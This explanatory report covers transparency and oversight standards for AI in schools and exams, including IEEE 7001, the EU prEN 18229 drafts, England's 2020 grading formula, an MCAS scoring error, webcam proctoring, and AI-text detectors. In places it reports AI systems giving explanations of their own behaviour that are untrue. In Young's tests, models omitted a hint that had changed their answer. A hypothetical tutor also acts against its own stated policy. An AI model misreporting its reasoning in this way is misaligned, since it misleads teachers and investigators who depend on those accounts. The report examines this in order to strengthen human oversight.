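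| 4 | A "what would you do if …?" function | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels build on each other. The users' levels don't, so a product can meet 1 and 3 without meeting 2.

### Scoring an AI tutor

Suppose an AI tutor asks a pupil to add 1/3 and 1/4. She answers 2/7, and the tutor gives her a hint about common denominators. The tutor comes with a short guide for pupils and a "Why this hint?" button, but no demonstration mode.

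For the student, the guide meets level 1, but level 2 is missing. The button appears to meet level 3, but the definition requires honest information about causes, so the assessor shouldn't award the level just because pressing the button produces text. In Young's tests, the models often failed to mention a hint that had changed their answer. The assessor could change the pupil's answer from 2/7 to 5 and check whether the tutor's hint and its stated reason change together.

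In 2021 Winfield and colleagues thought levels 3 and 4 were beyond the state of the art in robotics. Today chatbots can give a fluent answer to "why did you do that?", but the answer may not be true.

Level 4 is easier to check. The assessor asks, "What would you do if I asked for the answer straight away?" and the tutor replies that it would give a hint first. She then does exactly that in fifty new sessions. If the tutor gives the full solution in twenty of them, it shouldn't get level 4.

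Suppose the investigator is looking into why no alert reached the safeguarding lead after a pupil wrote that she had hurt herself. The AI tutor keeps the whole conversation, so the investigator can replay it (level 1), and it timestamps every message and reply (level 2). It also logs that its distress detector gave the message 0.31, below the alert threshold of 0.50, and raised no alert. This records the reason for the decision, which is probably what the investigator most wants to know. But level 3 requires a recognised log format, and the company uses its own. Because the levels are cumulative, the tutor stays at level 2.

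This seems harsh on the tutor, but the rule exists because an investigator who deals with thirty suppliers can't learn thirty formats, and a supplier that designs its own format can leave out information that would embarrass it.

### What a score leaves out

Winfield and colleagues use the example of RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot for conversation. They score it 1 and 2 for users, 1 for the public and 2 for each of the other groups. They give it a 2 for investigators only because they assume its makers have added a data recorder, which an earlier risk assessment had found missing.

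That risk assessment also found that a child might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cares about her. RoboTED gets level 1 for users partly because the manual warns parents about these risks. The warning is useful, but it doesn't make the bear less addictive. A high score means that people can find out what a product does, even if what it does is bad for children.

The threshold for compliance is also very low, since a system only has to reach level 1 for a single group. An AI tutor with a decent manual and no other transparency measures would qualify. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider a bare claim of compliance misleading, and want a statement of the level reached for each group, with the evidence. A school should ask for that statement.

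The pupil whose essay got 12 out of 20 does not clearly belong to any group in the scheme, because her teacher is the one who uses the marking tool. The nearest group is the general public. For that group, level 1 requires the system to identify itself as a machine, and level 2 adds information about the data it collects. Neither level includes an explanation of why the tool proposed 12.

Buyers can also use the levels before a product exists. In another of the paper's examples, a company planning a hospital cleaning robot writes down the level it needs for each group and why it doesn't need a higher one. A group of schools could do the same in a tender, for example by asking for levels 1 and 3 for pupils and level 3 for investigators. Suppliers would then have to justify anything less.

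### Telling children in words they can use

Another IEEE standard from 2021, number 2089, covers digital services that children use. It draws on principles from the 5Rights Foundation and mainly sets out processes. A company has to recognise that some of its users are children, take account of their capacities and rights, and present its information and terms in a way that suits their age. For a twelve-year-old starting a chat with an AI tutor, that would mean a line such as "Your teacher can read what you write here" beside the box where she types, rather than deep in the terms and conditions.

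A process standard lets an assessor examine how the company chose its wording. Someone still has to test whether children understand it, for example by asking thirty twelve-year-olds who they think can read their messages.

### The European drafts and their stages

JTC 21 has split logging, transparency and oversight into separate parts of a draft European standard, prEN 18229. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives the stage the logging part has reached, StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the transparency part, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives the dates for the oversight part.

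| Text | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Out for comment and voting ("enquiry") since 28 May 2026; publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft, listed without a date |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Out for comment in Germany from 7 August to 7 October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | What AI logs contain | Final draft in spring 2026 |
| EN ISO/IEC 12792 | Shared vocabulary for transparency information | Published November 2025 |

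The last two come from the international bodies ISO and IEC, and European committees adopt or build on such texts. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) describes the two logging standards as dividing the work, with the technical foundations laid at international level. ISO/IEC 24970 could eventually provide the recognised log format that the tutor in the example lacked.

The whole programme is late. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two organisations' boards asked in October 2025 for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026. The logging standard is forecast to be finished five months after that. If that forecast holds, suppliers will have about six months with the finished text before the high-risk duties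 begin on 2 December 2027, during which the Commission must also assess and cite it.

AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a *Human oversight guideline* (2025) for use until the harmonised standards are ready. A Spanish supplier would be sensible to follow it, but doing so gives no presumption of conformity.

### Inside the logging draft

The logging draft defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that doesn't happen, so the log can record that the product failed to send a safeguarding alert.

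It also bases how long logs must be kept on the harm that could occur. The provider has to consider whether any harm it has identified would be irreversible. If so, it must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum. A university place lost through a wrong mark is arguably irreversible, but the provider makes that judgement, and keeping logs costs it money.

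The draft is less helpful to the pupil. It describes traceability as being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was working, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it ran as the version on the market and within its intended purpose. A log could make this possible without showing why her essay got 12.

### Inside the oversight draft

DIN publishes the contents list of the oversight draft and sells the full draft from €105.20. The headings on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on moving the system to a safe state, closely follow Article 14 of the AI Act. Other headings cover matters that the Article leaves vague or omits, including "reaction timeframe", "overload and conflict" and "testing for automation bias".

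These are the right subjects. The main problem for the teacher with 120 essays was lack of time, and a test for automation bias would go well beyond a warning banner. But much depends on the wording under each heading, such as whether the test must use planted errors or can be a questionnaire.

The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. It also has a clause on measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, which limits residual risk, the risk that remains after the provider's own precautions. This suggests that a provider won't be able to build a poor product and just tell schools to be careful with it.

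### A certified company can sell an unsafe product

ISO and IEC are preparing their own document on oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. The draft was open for comment until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025). The word "guidance" is in its title, so suppliers should expect recommendations rather than pass-or-fail requirements.

Suppliers are more likely to advertise ISO/IEC 42001, which was published in 2023 and against which companies can already be certified. It covers an organisation's management system for AI, including its policies, division of responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. An auditor visits the company to examine these arrangements. A company could pass and still sell a marking tool whose marks teachers cannot change, provided that it had assessed the risk and recorded a decision to accept it. A head teacher who sees "ISO 42001 certified"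 in a brochure learns something about how the company is run, but would still need to check that teachers can override the tool.

Chumachenko and colleagues recommend ISO/IEC 42001 as preparation for the AI Act, which is reasonable, since a company with no process for assessing risks will struggle with any law. It doesn't replace the Act's requirements, though. Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, and the European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for meeting that requirement. It found that the two texts define "risk" in fundamentally different ways and that their management systems have fundamentally different purposes. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, including uncertainty about the company's own objectives, while the AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 is therefore writing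 a separate standard for Article 17, prEN 18286, which went out for comment in October 2025 (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* lists it among management-system standards). This standard also covers the provider's organisation, so a school will need evidence about the product as well.

### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

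The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It also cited a questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

The point about expertise is fair, since someone who has built a logging system will write a better logging standard than someone who hasn't. The questionnaire is weaker evidence. The Commission admits that it holds no official statistics, and the committee's membership list doesn't record members' employers. An "independent" member could be a consultant whose client is a large technology company. Counting members also doesn't show who has the time to write the drafts.

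The committee's secrecy is harder to defend than the presence of companies on it. Its code of conduct stops members from revealing each other's affiliations without consent, and its minutes are not public. When the European Ombudsman opened the inquiry, she quoted the Commission's explanation that data protection and copyright prevent wider sharing. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she credited the Commission with clarifying its role but found that important transparency issues remained, and asked to meet its staff.

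The texts are easier to access than they first appear. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission interprets this as applying only after it has cited a standard. Before then, a small supplier or a parents' group may have to buy a draft. However, anyone can read and comment on the oversight draft on BSI's public web page, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, which shows four comments.

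### Consumers, unions and children's charities

EU law gives certain outside interests a recognised role in standard-setting, and the EU helps fund it. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness, and its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) reports that an ANEC representative joined as co-chair. Small Business Standards runs the working group on risk and quality management. The Commission names 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit as active participants among charities and other public-interest groups.

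The committee also includes members that are not companies, but they have far fewer resources. ANEC's EU operating grant averages €1.37 million a year, and it has to cover standards for every kind of consumer product. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process. None of the groups it names specifically represents schools or exam boards, which is a serious gap if the committee's idea of oversight is going to shape how teachers check marks.

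The decision to speed up work on the standards may have made participation harder. A small group of already active experts finishes the drafts before the working groups see them "for information and final comments". A charity with one part-time expert can do much less at that point than during drafting. But further delay would also have harmed the people these charities represent, because the shortage of standards was the main argument for postponing pupils' protections until December 2027.

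### Can a committee define "effective" oversight?

Two schools could buy the same marking tool. One gives its teachers ten minutes per essay and shows the marking criteria on screen, while the other gives them one minute and no criteria. The first school's teachers will catch more errors, so testing the product alone cannot establish that oversight is effective in both schools.

The European draft standards apply to every sector, and the Commission's rules limit what they can require of schools. Under the Commission's checklist for assessing standards, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not an organisation's competence or resources. A harmonised standard is therefore poorly suited to requiring ten minutes of a teacher's time per essay. Standards are also supposed to avoid interpreting the law, but a committee can hardly write a test for "effective" oversight without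 doing so.

A standard could instead require the supplier to report the conditions under which oversight worked. For example, the instructions might state that reviewers caught 60% of planted errors when they had ten minutes per essay, and 15% when they had one minute. A head teacher could compare those times with the time her staff will have. Winfield and colleagues hoped that the general text of IEEE 7001 would be followed by versions for particular sectors. An education version of an oversight standard could specify the essays, planted errors and time allowed in the test.

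Whether 60% is good enough depends on how much a wrong mark harms a pupil and how much checking a school system can afford. Engineers have no special authority to decide that. The committees should write the test, but education ministries and exam boards should set the pass mark because they answer to the public for their results. They can write the pass mark into their purchasing contracts without waiting for publication in the Official Journal.

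## Three test cases: marking, exam monitoring and AI-text detection

Exam authorities and universities were using automated systems for important decisions before most of these laws and standards existed. Their students' experiences test the requirements for human oversight and transparency better than any supplier's demonstration.

### How England graded students without exams

On 18 March 2020 the UK government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Students would instead get the grade they would most likely have achieved, according to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, the interim report of Ofqual, England's exams regulator. For each subject, teachers sent the exam boards a grade for every student and a ranking from strongest to weakest. Ofqual expected the teachers' grades to be too generous overall, so the boards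 standardised them with a formula.

The formula first worked out how many of each grade a school should get. Leaving out a final national adjustment, the share of students at or above a given grade was

*C* + *r* × (*q* − *p*).

Here *C* is the share of the school's students who reached that grade in recent years, *q* is the share of this year's students expected to reach it, based on their earlier exam results and national patterns, and *p* is the same figure for the school's previous students. The last term, *r*, is the proportion of this year's students whose earlier results were on record.

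For example, a class of 20 might be in a school where 20% of students usually got an A or better. This year's students all have earlier exam results on record, and they did better in those exams than previous years' students, so *q* is 30% and *p* is 25%. The school's share is 20% + (30% − 25%) = 25%, so the class gets five grades of A or better. If the teacher proposed nine, the students she ranked sixth to ninth each get a B.

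The statistics were too unreliable for small classes, so teachers' grades counted for more in those classes and decided the result in classes of about five or fewer. This favoured private schools, which tend to have smaller classes. When A level results came out on 13 August, nearly 40% of grades were lower than teachers had proposed.

Ofqual (2024) uses the term "AI" for systems that can adapt beyond their original purpose and make decisions without a person, and notes that people sometimes confuse ordinary statistical modelling with them. The formula wasn't AI by that definition, but it is still a fair test of oversight and transparency because it decided grades across the country and no teacher could change the result.

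### Why publishing the method didn't help

Ofqual had explained part of the method in advance. Its *Letter to heads of centre* referred schools to a short film and a factsheet about the model, and said that the precise details would follow on results days. Ofqual had some reason to wait, because a school with the full formula could have worked out its grades early. But waiting also meant that outsiders couldn't test the finished model before it affected anyone.

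Critics understood the model well enough to object in advance. In a 2020 email released under freedom of information law and published in *Schools Week* (Dickens, 2021), one critic complained that the model would judge students on their school's past results and not on individual merit, which would hurt schools that were improving.

The student ranked sixth could have been given an excellent explanation: "Your school was due five grades of A or better, and your teacher ranked you sixth." It is short and true, anyone can redo the calculation, and it shows her what would have changed the result. It would probably have met the test that the Court of Justice later set in the case of the refused phone contract. But it also makes her grade look less justified, because she learns that her own work counted only through her place in the ranking.

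Ofqual wanted the year's grades as a whole to keep their value, and it told heads in a letter that universities and employers could have confidence in them. A formula can get the national totals about right while giving many individuals the wrong grade. Publishing the formula lets people see the errors but gives them no way to correct them.

### An appeal with no script to re-mark

Under the official guidance, *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level*, students couldn't appeal on their own, and nobody could challenge a teacher's ranking as a matter of judgement. A school could appeal if someone had used the wrong data, or if it could show that its past results were a poor guide to its 2020 students.

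These grounds mostly covered whether the boards had done the calculation properly. The sixth student complained that the calculation, even done properly, gave her the wrong grade. In a normal year, a second examiner could have re-read her exam script. In 2020 there was no script, so whoever heard her appeal would have had little to look at except the ranking and the formula.

In the week of the results, ministers let schools appeal on the basis of mock exams, but schools set and mark mocks in different ways, and some hadn't held any. On 17 August the government and Ofqual replaced the standardised grades with teachers' grades wherever the teacher's grade was higher (*Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). The share of A level grades in England at A or above rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, so the change almost certainly left many students with grades that were too high.

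A better design would have collected evidence about individual students in advance. The boards could have sent schools provisional grades in July and asked for samples of marked work in disputed cases. This would have been slow, and uneven because some students had more work on file than others, but reviewers would have had the student's own work to judge.

### A zero that should have been a six

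Each year, Massachusetts gives its school districts preliminary test results and a period to report discrepancies. This process revealed an AI scoring error in 2025.

Massachusetts's state tests, known as MCAS, include essays. In grades 3 to 8, software scores each essay first and trained human scorers check 10% of them, according to the state education department's page *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. In grade 10, software and a person each score every essay. Any essay the software can't score goes to a human scorer.

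In mid-July a teacher in Lowell noticed scores that looked wrong, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). Crocker-Roberge re-read three of the essays and thought one was off by one point and another by two. She gave the third a 6 out of 7; its original score was 0. The testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated, rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches, and had fixed the problem by early August.

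The state put the total at about 1,400 wrong scores out of 750,000 essays, fewer than one in 500, and blamed a temporary technical fault. It also said the fault affected an average of one or two students' scores in each of 145 districts. These figures seem inconsistent, because 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district. Both could be right if rescoring left most students' overall results unchanged.

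The 10% check should have picked up some of these essays. If the errors were evenly spread over grades 3 to 8, human scorers would have seen about 140 of them. (With errors this rare, a random sample of about 1,600 essays has a 95% chance of including at least one.) Perhaps the errors weren't evenly spread, or perhaps scorers corrected the scores they saw one at a time and nobody asked why the software had been so far out. Checking individual essays can reveal a problem with the system only if someone collects the large disagreements and looks for a common cause.

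The teacher in Lowell found the error because she could compare the score with the essay. She also knew the children, which may have helped. But this depended on somebody choosing to open the essays in July, and a zero for a good essay is one of the easiest scoring errors to notice. A 4 for an essay that deserved a 5 would be much easier to miss. The software could have reduced the reliance on luck by holding back any zero for an essay of normal length until a person had read it.

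### Ofqual's rule against AI as sole marker

England's rules would not allow an exam board to mark GCSEs the way Massachusetts scores its younger pupils' essays. In September 2023, Ofqual told all exam boards and other awarding organisations that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. It confirmed this in a January 2026 blog post, *Using AI in marking*, which described AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Ofqual published an updated policy on 16 July 2026 but said that its approach "remains the same", according to *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, the association for teachers of deaf children.

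Part of the reason is how Ofqual defines an assessor. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes Ofqual's rules, under which an assessor is "a person" who uses a set of criteria to judge what a learner has achieved. Ofqual also worries about bias, inaccuracy and marks that nobody can explain. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs the present appeals system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the main marker. A human examiner can usually say which part of the marking scheme an answer failed to meet. An AI's stated reasons may have had little to do with its mark, so a reviewer who starts from them could be defending reasoning that didn't produce the mark.

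Ofqual sees a use for AI in training markers and checking their work. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* gives Bauckham's example of software that detects unexpected patterns in an examiner's marking. This arrangement is sound because a senior examiner can read the scripts that led to an alert.

Some people in the industry think regulators ask too much of AI and too little of people. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that examiners get tired and drift from the standard. The association, whose members include technology providers, describes a project in which AI matched moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses. Answers on which the AI had low confidence went to a person.

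That is encouraging, but at 91% agreement, up to 900 in every 10,000 marks would still differ from the benchmark. To judge the figure, an exam board would need to know how often trained examiners match the same benchmark, and how many of those 900 marks the software had sent to a person. The published evidence seems to support Ofqual's view that the case for AI has to be made separately for each context, since marking maths and marking English are very different jobs.

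The rule's weak point is the word "sole", because a board could claim that AI wasn't the sole marker if an examiner approved its marks without reading the students' work. Ofqual's definition probably rules this out, since someone who hasn't read the work can't judge it. The Massachusetts arrangement for grade 10 is safer if the human scorer doesn't see the software's score first.

### "Face not found"

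During the pandemic Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at VU Amsterdam, had to take exams at home using Proctorio, a program that watches candidates through a webcam. The program checked for a face before showing the questions. She got messages such as "room too dark" and "face not found", according to DutchNews' *Software algorithm may have discriminated student* (2022). The program worked when she shone a lamp directly at her face. Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* adds that it logged her out several times.

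She complained to the university, which denied that her skin colour had anything to do with it and said that other students had also struggled to log in. She then went to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that gives non-binding rulings on discrimination.

In December 2022 the Institute found enough evidence to suspect discrimination. Research had shown that face-detection software generally works less well on darker skin, and the student's experience fitted that pattern. The university pointed to an outside investigation that Proctorio had commissioned, but it was unpublished. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reports that the university also had not disclosed how long other students took to log in. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to refute the suspicion.

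The Institute's final ruling, on 17 October 2023, cleared the university's use of the software. The Institute accepted the university's evidence that Pocornie did not experience more problems than other students. But the university had discriminated in handling her complaint, according to Ad Valvas' *VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) reports that the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. The university apologised and said it would review its complaints procedures and reconsider remote exams.

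The ruling was about one student's exams, and VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) describes the finding as one about "this individual case". The ruling doesn't show that the software was racist or that it was fair, although people sometimes tell the story each way. Data from many students would be needed to show whether Proctorio's face check failed more often for dark-skinned students in general.

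Pocornie could see only her own screen, while the university and Proctorio controlled the records of everyone else's logins. The burden of proof shifted to them only after an interim ruling. *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), from the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, discusses the case under a heading about how difficult algorithmic discrimination is to prove. Documentation would have helped most. If Proctorio had published failure rates by skin tone and lighting, the university could have checked them before buying the software, and Pocornie wouldn't have had to rely on a lamp and some error messages as evidence. The AI Act classes exam monitoring as high-risk and will require providers to give schools this kind of information from December 2027.

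She also needed a person who could let her in. A member of staff on a video call could have seen her face, checked her student card and skipped the automatic check. A review of the recording a week later would have come too late, because she had already lost time and composure at the start of the exam.

### Whether reviewing flags removes the bias

Universities often answer worries about biased monitoring by saying that the software only flags behaviour and a person decides. Similarly, Ofqual told exam boards in December 2023 that using AI as the only remote invigilator is unlikely to comply with its rules.

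A human decision is better than an automatic penalty, but it doesn't remove bias in who gets flagged. Suppose two groups of candidates contain the same number of cheats. The software flags 2% of honest candidates and 30% of cheats in group A, but 6% of honest candidates and 60% of cheats in group B. The reviewer treats both groups alike, clearing nine in ten of the honest candidates who were flagged and confirming every cheat she sees.

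| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest candidates | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest candidates flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Honest candidates still accused after review | 2 | 6 |
| Cheats | 50 | 50 |
| Cheats flagged and confirmed | 15 | 30 |

Her review prevents 72 false accusations, but an honest candidate in group B is still three times more likely to be accused than one in group A. Sixty honest people in group B, compared with 20 in group A, also had a stranger study a recording of their bedroom and may have waited weeks for a result.

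The bottom row of the table, which is easier to overlook, shows that the university has recorded 36 cases in group B and 17 in group A, although both groups cheat equally often. Staff who read those records may conclude that group B needs closer watching, and a supplier that uses confirmed cases to train the next version of its software would build the bias into that version. The reviewer can't correct this, however fair she is, because she never sees the 35 cheats in group A whom the software missed.

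Only a reviewer who made no mistakes would remove all the false accusations, and even then the unequal scrutiny and the missed cheats would remain. A real reviewer's error rate may also differ between the groups. If poor lighting confuses the software, it may also make the recording harder for the reviewer to judge.

Two additions would do more than a second reviewer. Staff could watch a random sample of recordings that the software didn't flag, to estimate what it misses in each group. The university could also publish flag rates by group, so that a threefold difference is visible before anyone has to complain. Both require the university to hold information about candidates' ethnicity or disability, which some will reasonably be reluctant to give.

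A monitoring flag at least comes with a recording. If the alert reads "looked away 14 times", the reviewer can watch all 14 and may see the candidate look up at the ceiling to think. She can't see what is on the wall beside the camera. The recording will therefore often leave her unsure, but it can show that the software was wrong.

### How often detectors accuse honest writers

An AI-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. Early detectors relied heavily on perplexity, a measure of how hard each word is to predict from the words before it. Language models tend to choose predictable words, so these detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of AI writing. People writing in a second language also tend to use common words in common patterns, so detectors could mistake their writing for AI text.

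In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test. The detectors classified more than half of the essays as AI-generated, but were almost always right about essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact* (2025), which reprints the study. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). When the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer essays, so using AI in this way would have made the students' work less likely to be classified as AI-generated.

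That study is now out of date, since it used small samples and detectors that companies have since replaced. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that its product treated non-native writers significantly differently only in texts under its 300-word minimum.

Some current detectors are much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two, GPTZero and Pangram, on university admissions essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT came out, so nearly any flag was false. Both had very low false positive rates when the researchers counted only the label "AI" as a flag. Pangram's rate was much higher when they also counted the label "mixed". GPTZero's rose only a little when they included "mixed" labels, but about tenfold when they also accepted lower-confidence results.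 A school that treats "mixed" as an accusation may therefore be using a far less accurate test than the one advertised.

A student's chance of being wrongly flagged also rises with the number of essays they submit. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays and its errors are independent, a student who submits four has a 3.9% chance of at least one false flag. Over a school career, an honest student whose writing style the detector tends to misclassify could be flagged several times.

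However, the largest recent comparison, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), found false positive rates on human-written text ranging from 0.0% to 100.0% across 13 detectors. It used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each paired with a professionally edited version, so the author and topic stayed constant within each pair. The same edits raised the AI score in some detectors and lowered it in others, so a student can't protect herself by writing more plainly or more elegantly.

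Neither end of that range describes a typical commercial product. A detector that never flags anything also has a false positive rate of zero, so that rate means little without the share of AI text the detector catches. A school needs both figures for the product and setting it uses, measured on writing like its pupils', because claims that AI detectors in general are accurate or biased are too broad to help it.

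For some groups that evidence barely exists. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites only anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic writers' style for a machine's. According to the forensic linguistics review, detectors also do badly on short passages and on AI-written sentences that a person has edited. Much of what pupils now hand in probably contains such edited sentences.

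### Eighteen wrong flags out of 98

Even a fairly accurate detector produces a troubling number of false accusations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 900. It flags 80 AI-written essays and 18 honest ones, so more than one in six of its 98 flags are wrong. It also misses 20 AI-written essays.

A teacher who hears "2% false positives" may think that a flagged pupil is 98% likely to have cheated. The real figure here is 82%, and it depends on how many pupils cheat:

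| AI-written essays per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 14 | 6% |
| 100 | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| 20 | 16 | 20 | 55% |

In a class where almost nobody cheats, most of the same detector's flags are wrong. Nobody knows the true number of AI-written essays, so a school can't tell what share of its flags are wrong. Official counts don't show the true number either. LBC's *Pupils who use AI to complete coursework face 'life-altering' penalties, Ofqual says* reports only 100 proven cases of AI plagiarism in GCSEs, AS and A levels in England in summer 2025, but Chowen's (2026) *Student AI confessions prompted rethink, says Bauckham* reports that students have privately admitted to Bauckham that they use AI.

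The average also hides differences between pupils. If 100 of the 900 honest writers use English as a second language and the detector wrongly flags 10% of them, that is ten pupils. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 800, that is eight more. The overall rate would still be 2%, but more than half of the wrong flags would fall on a ninth of the honest pupils.

### What a teacher can check a flag against

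When a plagiarism checker flags an essay, it shows the source, so the teacher can compare the two texts. An AI-text detector has no source to show and usually gives a label and a probability. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out that nobody can cross-check this output against evidence.

A teacher who re-reads a flagged essay is judging the same words the detector analysed. If she finds the prose smooth and a bit generic, she may be reacting to the features that triggered the flag. A second detector isn't much better. If two detectors each wrongly flagged 2% of honest essays and their errors were independent, both would flag the same honest essay only once in 2,500 times, but a careful, formulaic writer is likely to be flagged by both for the same reason. A teacher who asks a chatbot whether it wrote the essay gets another guess, because the chatbot normally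 has no record of other people's conversations.

To review the flag properly, she needs evidence about how the pupil produced the essay. Bauckham calls teachers' knowledge their "most powerful weapon", because they can tell when coursework doesn't match a pupil's earlier work. This knowledge is useful evidence, but it works against a pupil who has improved quickly. A teacher who met the class in September may not have it, and an examiner who has never met the pupil doesn't. Drafts and a document's editing history also help, but a pupil who retypes an AI's text will leave a history of typing too.

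A conversation about the essay is probably the best check for most schools. Suppose the teacher talks to all 98 flagged pupils, and 90% of the honest ones and 30% of those who used AI convince her that their work is genuine. She clears 16 of the 18 honest pupils and 24 of the 80 who used AI. She then accuses 58 pupils, two of them wrongly, so the share of accusations that are false falls from 18% to about 3%. However, 44 AI-written essays now go unpunished, up from 20, and the interviews take her perhaps 16 hours at ten minutes each. A school that thinks a false accusation is much worse than a missed cheat should accept these drawbacks.

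These figures assume that the conversation and the detector don't fail for the same pupils. A shy pupil working in her second language could easily fail both, so the teacher should let her use her notes when she explains the argument.

Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), a non-binding advice note for exam boards, says that detection tools should be "sources of evidence rather than ... sole determinants" and advises boards to consider false positives and false negatives. The advice is sound, but a school can nominally follow it by having a teacher look at the score and the essay and then agree with the score. The note would be stronger if it named at least one kind of evidence, beyond the score and the essay, that schools must consider.

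Ofqual increasingly seems to doubt that such evidence can be found after the work is finished. In November, Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) said that it is getting harder to establish reliably whether unsupervised extended writing is entirely a student's own. Ofqual will propose changes to coursework in A level history and the three A level English qualifications. Bauckham has suggested more supervision, fuller referencing, or a written or spoken exam linked to the coursework. All of these create evidence of authorship while the student is working, but they somewhat restrict the long, independent essays that many teachers value.

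### Evidence from outside the system

The overseer's job title made little difference in these cases. What mattered was whether she had something to compare the output with.

| Case | The system's output | What a reviewer could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| England, 2020 | A grade based on the school's record and the student's rank | No exam script, and no agreed alternative |
| Massachusetts, 2025 | A score for an essay | The essay and the scoring criteria |
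| VU Amsterdam | "Face not found" | The student's face, if someone had been watching, and other students' login records |
| AI-text detector | A label and a probability | Nothing, unless the teacher has drafts, earlier work or a conversation |

The review in Massachusetts worked because the teacher could read the essay and see that a zero was absurd. In England, without such evidence, even a conscientious official with plenty of time could do little for the sixth student. Evidence doesn't guarantee a good review, as the experiment with Greek teachers showed, but without it an overseer can only trust or distrust the output and can't tell which results are wrong.

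The people affected by a decision may also lack the outside evidence needed to check it. VU Amsterdam had the login records that could test Pocornie's complaint, but she didn't. It helps to give affected people, along with the result, a copy of whatever a reviewer would need, such as their scored essay or the log of their failed logins. They have the strongest reason to look for an error, at least when it goes against them.

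Before buying any of these systems, a school can ask the supplier to describe a wrong output and say what a teacher would check to find the error. With an essay marker, the teacher would check the essay. The supplier of a text detector will have to name evidence that its product doesn't provide, and the school should make sure it has that evidence before accusing anyone.

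## AI tutors and companion chatbots: conversations with no adult present

A school can hold back an exam mark until a teacher has approved it, but a teacher can't approve every reply from an AI tutor without stalling the conversation. If thirty pupils each spend half an hour in the evening with a tutor that replies twice a minute, they receive 1,800 replies. A teacher who spent ten seconds checking each one would need five hours, so most replies would arrive too late for the pupils to continue that evening.

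Companion chatbots usually don't even have a teacher in the background. Scary Mommy's *New York's New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026) cites a report by Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns for children's safety online. The report found that 86% of children aged 9 to 17 used AI, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with a chatbot. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Here To Help Or Harm—or Both?* cites another study, in which 42% of teenagers said they or their peers had used AI as a friend or companion, and 19% reported a romantic relationship. Because these answers include peers, they probably overstate how many teenagers do this themselves.

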